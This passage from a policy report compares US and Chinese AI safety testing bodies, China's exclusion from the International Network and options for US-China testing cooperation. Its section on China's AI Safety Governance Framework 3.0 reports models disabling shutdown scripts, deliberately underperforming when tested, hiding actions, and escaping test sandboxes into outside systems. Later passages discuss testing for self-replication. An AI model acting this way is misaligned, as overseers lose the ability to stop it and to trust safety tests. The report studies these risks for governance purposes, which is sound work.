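Chinese officials acknowledge that the testing is incomplete. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of testing: the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator makes spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said there was still no routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. Both spoke in a state television report, which 央广网 carried in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*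 (2026). CAISI's tasks also include backdoors, so the two governments have the same gap, though each would mostly worry about the other's software.

### Loss of control in the national framework

Li and Wang were speaking about version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and its technical centre helped draft the text with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework therefore reflects official thinking much more directly than anything CnAISDA has published.

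TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a present concern. One of its five principles is to prevent it, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The framework also lists ways a model may depart from its developers' expectations. To finish a task, a model may take system privileges or outside resources without permission, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

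A separate box gives three examples from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, then entered real outside systems. This last example is almost certainly the OpenAI incident, though the text names no company. TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting models and trusting safety tests.

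An American tester would recognise every item on that list, which is a fuller official statement of the problem than anything in CAISI's task list. The framework also criticises closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit, and open models because anyone can remove their safeguards and no developer can repair every copy. US officials would be less receptive to other parts, such as the supply-chain risks, where TC260 lists "individual countries" that use export controls to hold back others.

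The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly said that version 2.0, which was also voluntary, could preview coming standards and perhaps regulations.

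Loss of control could become part of the compulsory checks only if someone turned the framework's warnings into a test with a method and a pass mark. Zhou's working group at TC260 would probably do this. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, safeguards, data protection and a scale for grading security capabilities. Agent safety comes closest, but none of the published priorities is specifically a test for dangerous capabilities, and none would require a company to give the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT a model before release.

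## Why is China outside the International Network?

China is not a member of the main group through which governments compare their AI testing methods. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now officially called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members have not changed since the launch. The organisers did not invite China to the first meeting, and China had no national institute to send. Those facts do not explain why China is still outside the network two years later, and no member government appears to have given a public reason.

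### From Seoul to San Francisco

The International Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement there about cooperating on the science of AI safety. According to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, an article by Elmgren and Guest from the week of the network's first meeting, the statement expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at the summit.

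The list of partners changed after the signing in Seoul. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Germany and Italy had signed but were missing from the list that the US government announced in September. Kenya was on that list although it had not signed. The ten members that met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

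The founding mission statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), sets out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to interpreting test results
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries in all regions

Each of the four comes with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members did not commit to sharing anything in particular.

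The statement contains no procedure for admitting new members. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, also found no formal rules on eligibility or decisions, and thought the network was more a gathering than an organisation. CSIS says that members decided by consensus or by opting in only because they had not agreed on any other method. If that is still the case, a new member would probably need the consent of all ten members, so a firm objection from the United States would be enough to keep China out.

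The network has gained no new members since, and this is not only about China. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the 2026 AI summit, where members planned to continue their discussions, but it is not listed as a member.

### What the network does now

The members agreed on the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and announces that Britain has become Network Coordinator. The United States, the network's first chair, had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months before the meeting, and Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A name about measurement was presumably easier for the Trump administration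 to accept.

Funding has also become less certain. At the 2024 launch, the US Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of this was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the new administration then largely dismantled.

Members have run joint tests, but most of the network's recent output is about testing methods. In February 2026 it published a list of practices its members agree on for automated evaluations and questions they have not settled. Its first full guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, says the guidance is for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks,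 keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find errors. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

Individual institutes have published papers alongside it. Canada's paper argues for openness about methods but recommends withholding cyber and weapons datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. France's covers what to test first when time, computing power and access are limited, which would be useful to almost any Chinese laboratory.

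Because these documents are public, China loses less by being outside the network than it might seem. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory can already follow the network's guidance, but can't argue over drafts or hear what members tell one another about tests that went wrong.

CAISI is still an active member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits it with founding the network under its old name. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says the agreed practices reflect many of its efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Although Britain coordinates the network, CAISI has had a good deal of influence on what the network publishes.

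NIST also says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An American official would have trouble reconciling that with a proposal to admit a Chinese member.

### Why China was not there in 2024

Little about this is documented. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the summit's safety pledge for companies, but China did not sign the statement that led to the network. In September 2024, Raimondo said she was still working out which scientists might come to San Francisco. In the Associated Press article *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (2024), she named AI "applied to nuclear weapons" and to bioterrorism as dangers every country should want to prevent. Some Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, according to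 DigiChina, but China had no formal place there.

The lack of a Chinese institute must have mattered to some extent, and DigiChina thinks it was at least part of the reason. But Elmgren and Guest point out that Kenya and Australia were invited without having institutes. Kenya had not even signed in Seoul. If members were required to have an institute, the organisers waived the rule for countries they wanted. Since February 2025, China has also had a body that calls itself the equivalent of an institute.

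The other explanations are inference. DigiChina reports three that observers were discussing privately:

- Chinese bureaucracy moved too slowly to create an institute in time.
- The organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners.
- Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

It concludes that "the back story remains unclear". Elmgren and Guest suggest that pride also played a part, because a country that wants to lead on AI governance would not want to be seen copying a British and American idea. Slow officials and pride could explain why China had no institute in 2024, but they explain its absence from the network now much less well.

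Li and Li (2024), two scholars based at Chinese universities, present the absence as a choice. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion piece in China Daily, they write that China meant to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts" to set norms. China's long-standing preference for the United Nations gives this some support, but China also keeps accepting seats at Western-led meetings. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, publicly called for a Chinese institute so that the country could take part in the growing network. Li and Li also insist that China "must not be excluded", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it chose to stay out.

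American reluctance seems the most likely main reason for China's absence. The United States hosted the first meeting and announced who would attend, and some of its officials had reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley. China had no institute of its own at the time, so nobody had to refuse it membership. This evidence is circumstantial, and China might have declined an invitation.

### Has China asked to join?

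There is no public record of the Chinese government or CnAISDA asking to join the network. But CnAISDA exists largely for this kind of international contact, and DigiChina wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA's creation might make it easier for China to join.

However, we can infer little from the silence about what Beijing wants. The network has no application procedure, so China would naturally start by privately asking the British coordinator, and neither side would have a reason to publish the answer. A public request would risk the snub that Chinese officials may have feared in 2024.

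No member government appears to have publicly supported or opposed CnAISDA's admission. Raimondo's 2024 remarks come closest to support, but they were about shared risks and visiting scientists. NIST came closest to opposing admission in a statement about authoritarian influence that doesn't name China.

### The arguments over admission

Adan and colleagues made the most detailed case for a Chinese role, though they wrote three months before CnAISDA appeared. They argued that China is close to the frontier, that more members would make testing standards more consistent across countries, and that people with other viewpoints might notice risks the current members miss. They also expected the United States and its allies to resist, so they proposed three levels of membership.

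| Level | Who would qualify | Rights | Possible Chinese participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate | Countries at an early stage, or ones that core members are reluctant to work with closely | Join working groups and use some resources, without a vote | The Chinese government |
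| Observer | Other governments, research bodies, companies, experts | Advise and join particular projects | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Tsinghua's governance institute, individual scientists |

Much of what members discuss would be fairly safe to share under such a scheme. Adan and colleagues give as examples how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, testing software, and the definition of an AI incident. The Shanghai laboratory already uses the British institute's software, so it could contribute to discussions of methods immediately. It has probably also tested more Chinese models for dangerous behaviour than most foreign institutes have, and its staff can read the developers' documents and talk to them in Chinese.

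That is a better argument for admitting the laboratory than for admitting CnAISDA. CSIS wanted the network to be open to more countries but suggested that newcomers first show a minimum of expertise and capacity. In 2024 it found that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff and most members had budgets of around $10 million a year. CnAISDA has no known staff or budget and would presumably send people from Tsinghua or Shanghai, who could attend just as well on behalf of their own institutions. Some current members would not have met the suggested minimum either. Kenya and Australia had no institute, and Elmgren and Guest describe the EU's AI Office as doing almost no research.

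CnAISDA's unclear official status is a more serious problem. The network's mission statement describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". A coalition like France's or Canada's can meet that description, and so can a university body like Singapore's institute, which is part of a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Their governments, unlike China's, have publicly given them the job. A short notice from a Chinese ministry would resolve most of this problem, and Beijing could easily issue one if it wanted to join.

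A notice could not remove the security objection. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared more widely. Some results also bear on national security, such as how well a model can help with a cyberattack. They also mention techniques for getting more out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own. The network has since published general advice on these techniques, but such advice is very different from the exact method that made one American model better at hacking. Singer and colleagues found little American interest in technical cooperation with China, and cite proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research.

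A Chinese delegate might also make the allies less frank with one another. A British tester might not tell an American colleague, for example, that a company had been difficult or that an expensive test had turned out to be worthless. How much would be lost depends on how much members say in the network's meetings now. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing early access to models across the whole network, and thought that methods for national-security tests might belong only among countries that already share intelligence. The most sensitive conversations therefore probably already take place between pairs of allies. The greater danger is that the other conversations would move there too, and that China would join a network whose meetings no longer included anything interesting.

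A temporary project would be the least risky way to test cooperation with China. Adan and colleagues suggest working groups with a fixed end date, so that a failed collaboration would do limited damage. The coming work on agents looks suitable, because Chinese standards officials have also made agent safety a priority for 2026. But the US would have to consent, or at least not object, and NIST's language doesn't suggest that it would do either.

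### Ties with Britain and Singapore

Members of the network can work with Chinese institutions without admitting China, and Britain and Singapore have done so. In October 2024 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Zeng Yi's city institute, hosted a meeting with the British institute. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. Singer and colleagues mention the Singapore project and think CnAISDA may find similar partners even if the United States does not work with it.

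The Singapore project is the more promising example because it involved attacking models, whereas a meeting may lead to nothing further. But the project seems to predate the academy's addition to the US Entity List, and the published account gives no sign that it continued afterwards. A Singaporean laboratory that depends on American models and chips would want to be careful about working with the academy now.

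Chinese scientists have a firmer place in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that Britain set up after Bletchley. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Zeng as China's representative, alongside members from network countries and from countries outside the network, such as Brazil and Chile. Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writer. Contributing gives Chinese experts a say in how an international group describes the risks, including loss of control. But the report reviews existing research, so working on it does not give them access to anyone's models.

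### The United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai

China still prefers to work through the UN, where every country has a vote and many like China's emphasis on development. Li and Li note that more than 140 countries supported China's General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity. But the UN's broad membership is a handicap for testing. Ten institutes with technical staff can agree on how many attempts a model should get at a task, but it is hard to imagine the General Assembly doing so.

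China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed within weeks, on 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that most of the early signatories are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

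President Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology. Xinhua, a state news agency, chose remarks that flatter the project, but the International Network is a small group of mostly rich countries and looks vulnerable to that criticism.

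WAICO rests on an agreement between states that their governments have to ratify, whereas the International Network has only a mission statement. China hosts WAICO, which is open to any country. One of the aims in its agreement is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its published aims do not mention testing frontier models. None of the founders named above belongs to the network.

The two could overlap later if WAICO took up safety testing, perhaps with CnAISDA's members as its experts. For now, WAICO has other priorities. When China became the first country to ratify the agreement, in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. He also said China would work to get the organisation running, so it was evidently not yet operating.

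## Are they true counterparts, and who else could fill the role?

CAISI and CnAISDA have a similar place in their countries' diplomacy, since each deals with AI safety institutes abroad. For a joint assessment they are a poor match. Against the five tests of a counterpart, they compare like this:

| Test | CAISI | CnAISDA | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to assess models | Yes, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks; its task list does not mention loss of control | Represents China abroad and advises the government; has no testing job | Poor match |
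| Authority to speak for its government | A government office, but the White House can overrule it | Has official backing to talk to foreigners, but no known power to promise anything | Closest match, because both are weak |
| Technical capacity | Its own testers, with more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No testers of its own; several members test models | Poor match for the network, fair for its best members |
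| Access to models | Voluntary pre-release access from five American developers, plus any open-weight model | None of its own; members seem to test mostly public models | Poor match |
| Stable staff and funding | $10 million a year and an acting head | No known staff or budget | Both fail, CnAISDA by more |

CAISI and CnAISDA are most alike in their limited authority, since both advise but neither can block a model or order a company to change it. No statute establishes CAISI, and CnAISDA has no published founding order, so either could be left with very little to do if senior leaders changed their minds.

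The biggest difference is that CAISI is an office with its own testers, while CnAISDA is a network that relies on its members to do the testing. If a new open-weight model came out and CAISI wanted a Chinese partner to run the same hacking tasks on it within a month, a manager at CAISI could assign the work to someone. At CnAISDA, somebody at Tsinghua would have to ask the Shanghai laboratory, which could decline. Asia Society thinks this difference in structure could complicate any attempt to name formal technical counterparts.

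Carnegie's Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls CnAISDA a first attempt at an AI safety institute and not really equivalent to CAISI or the British institute. His account of its origins helps explain the difference, since a body designed to get China into meetings would not need a laboratory. In 2024, he writes, foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for the International Network's first meeting (Kenya and Australia were admitted without one). Chinese experts then pressed the government to create one.

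Sheehan also says that he and others were told CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, though CnAISDA is not formally part of the government. This is second-hand, but it fits the public support from an NDRC official in 2025. If this is true, CnAISDA has a powerful patron, but that alone does not give it power of its own.

### The expertise–authority gap

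Asia Society expects any US–China dialogue on AI safety to be held back because the people who can test models are not the people who can make decisions about them.

On the American side, it describes CAISI as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director have more influence, but they mainly know about networks, attackers and secrets. Interpreting a benchmark, or judging how a model's behaviour will change once people use it, takes different skills and regular contact with the companies. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has not traditionally had a major role in AI and has only a small staff for the job.

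In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, the Foreign Ministry can negotiate, and the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT have the testers. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers have built ties with cyber and biosecurity agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions. It adds that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese AI companies, but not the close working relationship that CAISI's testers have with American ones.

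Sheehan independently finds much the same problem in Beijing, where the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power. Those who do have power often have little experience dealing with foreigners, or little desire to do so.

According to Asia Society, two presidents can therefore agree to talk and get "a channel rather than a process". Officials meet, but nobody in the room can define a threshold, test a model against it and make sure that action follows. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and uses bureaucracy only to explain why even moments of goodwill may produce so little.

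This seems right as a description of the two governments, but as an explanation of failure it rests heavily on one case, the Geneva talks of May 2024, and people disagree about what went wrong there. Asia Society blames generalist diplomats and security officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Americans did send technical experts, but China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion veered into politics and trade. In both accounts, at least one side lacked expertise. But the US administration also changed after the talks, which might have ended even a better-staffed channel.

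### How much authority does an exchange need?

The gap matters less if the two sides are not trying to bind each other. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to regularly exchange methods for assessing and reducing risks, without bargaining, so neither country's decision to adopt a test would depend on a promise from the other. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks sensible at home and tells the other about it.

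Under this model, testers make no commitments that a minister might later disown. Scientists from CAISI and Shanghai could compare how many attempts they give a model at a hacking task, and why, without having any power over companies. Treasury Secretary Bessent seems to have something similar in mind, since he expects the new dialogue to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

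They would still need permission. CAISI's staff work for an administration that has reportedly ordered them to stop publishing, and they could hardly send notes to Shanghai on their own initiative. Permission is much easier to get than the power to make commitments, but it has to last, because a single exchange about testing methods goes out of date within months.

Leaders can reach an understanding without testers, but checking whether the other side keeps to it may require technical expertise. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

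The gap between expertise and authority most harms work that needs both. For example, the two governments could agree not to allow the release of models above a certain level of hacking ability without extra safeguards. Testers would have to define that level and how to measure it, and someone with power over companies would have to enforce it. Similarly, whoever runs the incident channel must understand a technical failure quickly and be allowed to tell a rival about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments have not publicly said who will run the channel.

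The case for a purely technical exchange also has a weakness. If testers in both countries found that a popular open-weight model copied itself to avoid shutdown, they would want someone to act on it. CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the US government. The Shanghai laboratory's director chairs a national standards group, so he can take the finding there. Testers therefore don't need authority themselves, but they need a way to reach the people who have it, and at least one body on each side seems to have such a channel.

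Asia Society's standard is therefore right for a binding agreement but too strict for an exchange of methods. Asia Society partly concedes this, because it expects a layered arrangement in which expert bodies have their own technical channels under political supervision. It thinks even this arrangement will take one to two years to emerge.

### CnAISDA as a docking point

Singer and colleagues make a more modest case for CnAISDA. They argue that even if it adds no new capacity, it could give foreigners a clear "docking point" for coordinating with China. In a later AI Frontiers article, they call it an authoritative formal channel but admit that it had done little of substance about global risks.

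By this measure, CnAISDA's lack of a laboratory hardly matters. A foreign official who wants to know who in China tests for self-replication needs a name and an introduction, and Xue Lan could quickly provide both. Official approval probably helps too, since a Chinese laboratory must feel safer answering a foreign government, especially the American one, through a channel Beijing has accepted than on its own.

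But after an introduction, CAISI and the Shanghai team would have little reason to route messages through Tsinghua. The Shanghai laboratory also publishes in English and works with foreign software, so CAISI could find it without help. Sheehan says it is unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members. It is also unclear whether CnAISDA would be a more useful contact than they are.

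CnAISDA could also lose the role. Asia Society would welcome concentrating testing in a few CnAISDA members with real powers, but Beijing would then have to choose between rival organisations, which it avoided doing in 2025. The winning member would become the new partner, and CnAISDA might be left with only conferences to organise.

### The 2024 survey of possible counterparts

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign institutes had to work out whom to approach in China. In October 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to help by searching public sources for Chinese bodies that performed the core functions of the American and British institutes, which were technical research (including evaluations), standards, and international cooperation. It considered five the most promising.

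| Body | Recommended for | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Standards | No |
| Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | Through Tsinghua University |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | Yes |

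CnAISDA's launch four months later brought four of the five under one name. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to the survey describing CnAISDA as China's official counterpart and referring readers to newer work on it. Foreign institutes now had an obvious organization to contact first, but they had no new testing partner and still had to go to TC260 for standards.

The survey's list is less dated than its evidence. In 2024 the Shanghai laboratory's relevant work was mainly an evaluation platform and some benchmarks, and safety was not the laboratory's stated focus. CAICT was checking models on issues such as gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", although one of its benchmarks apparently also tested whether AI systems appealed for rights. An early draft of a TC260 testing standard mentioned long-term risks such as deception, but the first draft of the national version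 left them out.

Two years later the laboratory was testing whether agents copy themselves to safety, and TC260 was publishing warnings about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Those changes matter more to CAISI than the new association does, and the association seems to have had little to do with them.

The survey also had a good idea that the launch rather obscured, which was to choose a different counterpart for each job.

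### CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

This is the best pairing for running tests, because both teams already use Inspect and can download the same open-weight models. CAISI would bring strength in simulated attacks on company networks, and the laboratory in tests for self-replication. The laboratory has no known role in classified testing, but that matters less for CAISI's unclassified work than it would for the NSA.

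The serious objection to the laboratory is its primary aim, which IAPS described as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. Good testers and good developers both know how to get the most out of a model, so CAISI would be discussing useful techniques with an organisation meant to help Chinese companies catch up.

CAISI could share the tasks and the scoring but keep its best techniques to itself. A difference in scores might then only mean that one team was better at prompting. That is probably acceptable for a first project, and the teams could reduce the problem by agreeing on a simple method that both already use publicly.

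The two sides would have unequal access to models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, and that by July the US government had lifted its export restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A laboratory in Shanghai could not expect better treatment. It could work with CAISI on Chinese open-weight models and on American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not on the strongest American models.

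The laboratory can't commit the Chinese government, but for comparing results it doesn't have to.

### CAISI and the internet regulator

Sheehan thinks that if the aim were to change what companies must do, the best Chinese counterpart would be the Cyberspace Administration and the bodies under it. These include TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. He expects TC260's new working group on AI safety to become an important place where the Chinese state works out how to deal with frontier risks.

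Unlike CAISI's other possible partners, the regulator has both power over companies and direct access to the leadership. Its filing system already makes companies test their chatbots before launch, so the regulator could make a test for loss of control compulsory by adding it to the rules. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, so a finding that reached the regulator could reach Xi.

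It is still an awkward partner. Sheehan describes it as inward-looking and focused on ideology and online content, with little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. American politics would also be a problem, because some members of Congress want CAISI to publish more about Chinese censorship and would dislike seeing CAISI advise the censor.

The two sides would also have unequal powers. If CAISI and the regulator agreed on a good test, the regulator could impose it on Z.ai, while CAISI could only recommend it to OpenAI. Chinese officials might reasonably ask what they were getting in return.

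A narrower arrangement, in which CAISI and TC260's working group discuss test methods, looks more practical. NIST and TC260 both write standards, so the subject would be familiar to both sides, and they could avoid discussing censorship. These talks would not produce a joint test by themselves, but they might help one last longer if its method became part of a Chinese standard.

### One security agency with another

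*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the new US programme for testing models and wants access to all of them. China's nearest equivalent may be the Ministry of State Security, a foreign intelligence service that Sheehan says is involved in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. These two agencies would be the strongest pairing in terms of authority and access to secrets.

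This pairing would also be the worst at sharing tests, because each agency would be studying how models attack computers while the other was a likely target. Asia Society does not consider the NSA a logical participant in the early stages of a dialogue, and it cites recent Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure as one reason the subject is so sensitive.

The two agencies could deliver a believable warning, which would be useful in an emergency but is not the same as a joint assessment. If an AI system escaped during a test and began attacking servers in the other country, the agencies would be well placed to judge whether the attack was an accident. Theirs might be the only assurances that the other side's generals took seriously.

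The two governments could discuss weapons risks through a different channel. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological misuse may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, since neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities. The NNSA would be the obvious American participant, but no Chinese agency is publicly known to run classified tests of frontier models as the NNSA does. The two governments could still compare safeguards, such as the NNSA's classifiers.

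### A mixed delegation on each side

No single agency passes all five tests, so each government could send several. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend matching senior officials with senior officials and including technical experts from the main agencies.

Sheehan suggests that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already handles economic issues with Bessent, would be Bessent's natural counterpart. Sheehan also suggests that the NDRC could lead the Chinese delegation because it coordinates AI policy across ministries, and that the Cyberspace Administration could head a working group on testing. If the Foreign Ministry led instead, Sheehan would expect it to work through its arms control department. Sheehan adds that the United States does not get to choose China's representatives.

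The two countries' science offices could also take part, though neither tests models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, before the September talks, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Sheehan reports that people in China now call Yin's ministry "the OSTP of China", after Kratsios's office. He thinks the ministry is the best counterpart for discussing where the science is going.

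Of the arrangements considered here, only a mixed delegation could plausibly both make an agreement and understand it. Its size is an obvious danger. With trade officials leading both sides, an argument over chips could use up the time meant for testing, as politics reportedly did in Geneva. Turnover is also a danger, because the officials would have other jobs and the American ones might leave when the president does.

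The sensible remedy is a small permanent working group under the delegation, with the same testers at every meeting. CAISI would be the obvious American member. The Shanghai laboratory could do the technical work for China, with the Cyberspace Administration or the NDRC attending to give it official standing. CnAISDA's best-known figures could advise. Asia Society is watching whether China includes Zeng Yi, as a sign of how it will approach the talks.

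### Evaluators outside government

Non-governmental groups could begin without waiting for any of this. Concordia AI already runs regular tests of both countries' models, and Asia Society calls it the most active unofficial link between the two safety communities. Concordia AI could agree on a set of tasks with an American non-profit, run them on the same open-weight models and publish everything.

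Unofficial contacts also tend to last longer than official ones. Brookings' *From Geneva* draws on the experience of R. David Edelman, an American participant in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that had been going for seven years, longer than CAISI, its predecessor or CnAISDA has existed. The dialogue is evidence that people can keep talking through several changes of policy, though talking is much easier than testing and reveals less.

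Governments and companies would give the results less weight, and Chinese groups would face the same access problem that the think tank had with Mythos. Still, a non-governmental trial could cheaply test whether two teams in different countries get the same score from the same model, and an embarrassing result would not cause a diplomatic incident. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could then start with a method that others had already tried.

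## Do the US–China talks give the two bodies a role?

The talks have not given either body a role yet. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the dialogue to cover testing models before release, which is a large part of CAISI's work. But no official appears to have named CAISI or CnAISDA in connection with the talks. By the end of November, neither government seems to have reported holding the session promised for that month.

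### Geneva and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Asia Society describes a meeting run by generalists, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans also brought technical experts. The official readouts fit both accounts. All three delegation heads were policy officials, but the Americans could well have had experts in less senior roles.

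The readouts help more in explaining why the meeting was difficult. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting turned political because of the people China sent, but each side evidently arrived with a complaint that testers could not have settled.

The next opportunity came with Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) says the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the newly announced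 channels would deliver.

Reuters first reported the plan for an official AI dialogue on 21 July. By September, according to Asia Times (2026), frontier model risks and intellectual property protection were expected to top the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington.

### The September agreement

The AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Beijing therefore seems to regard the talks as a new series rather than a second round of the Geneva talks.

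The two governments published the results of their talks after Xi's visit ended on 25 September. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) adds some detail.

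| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November, or by the end of November in the Commerce Ministry's text |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |

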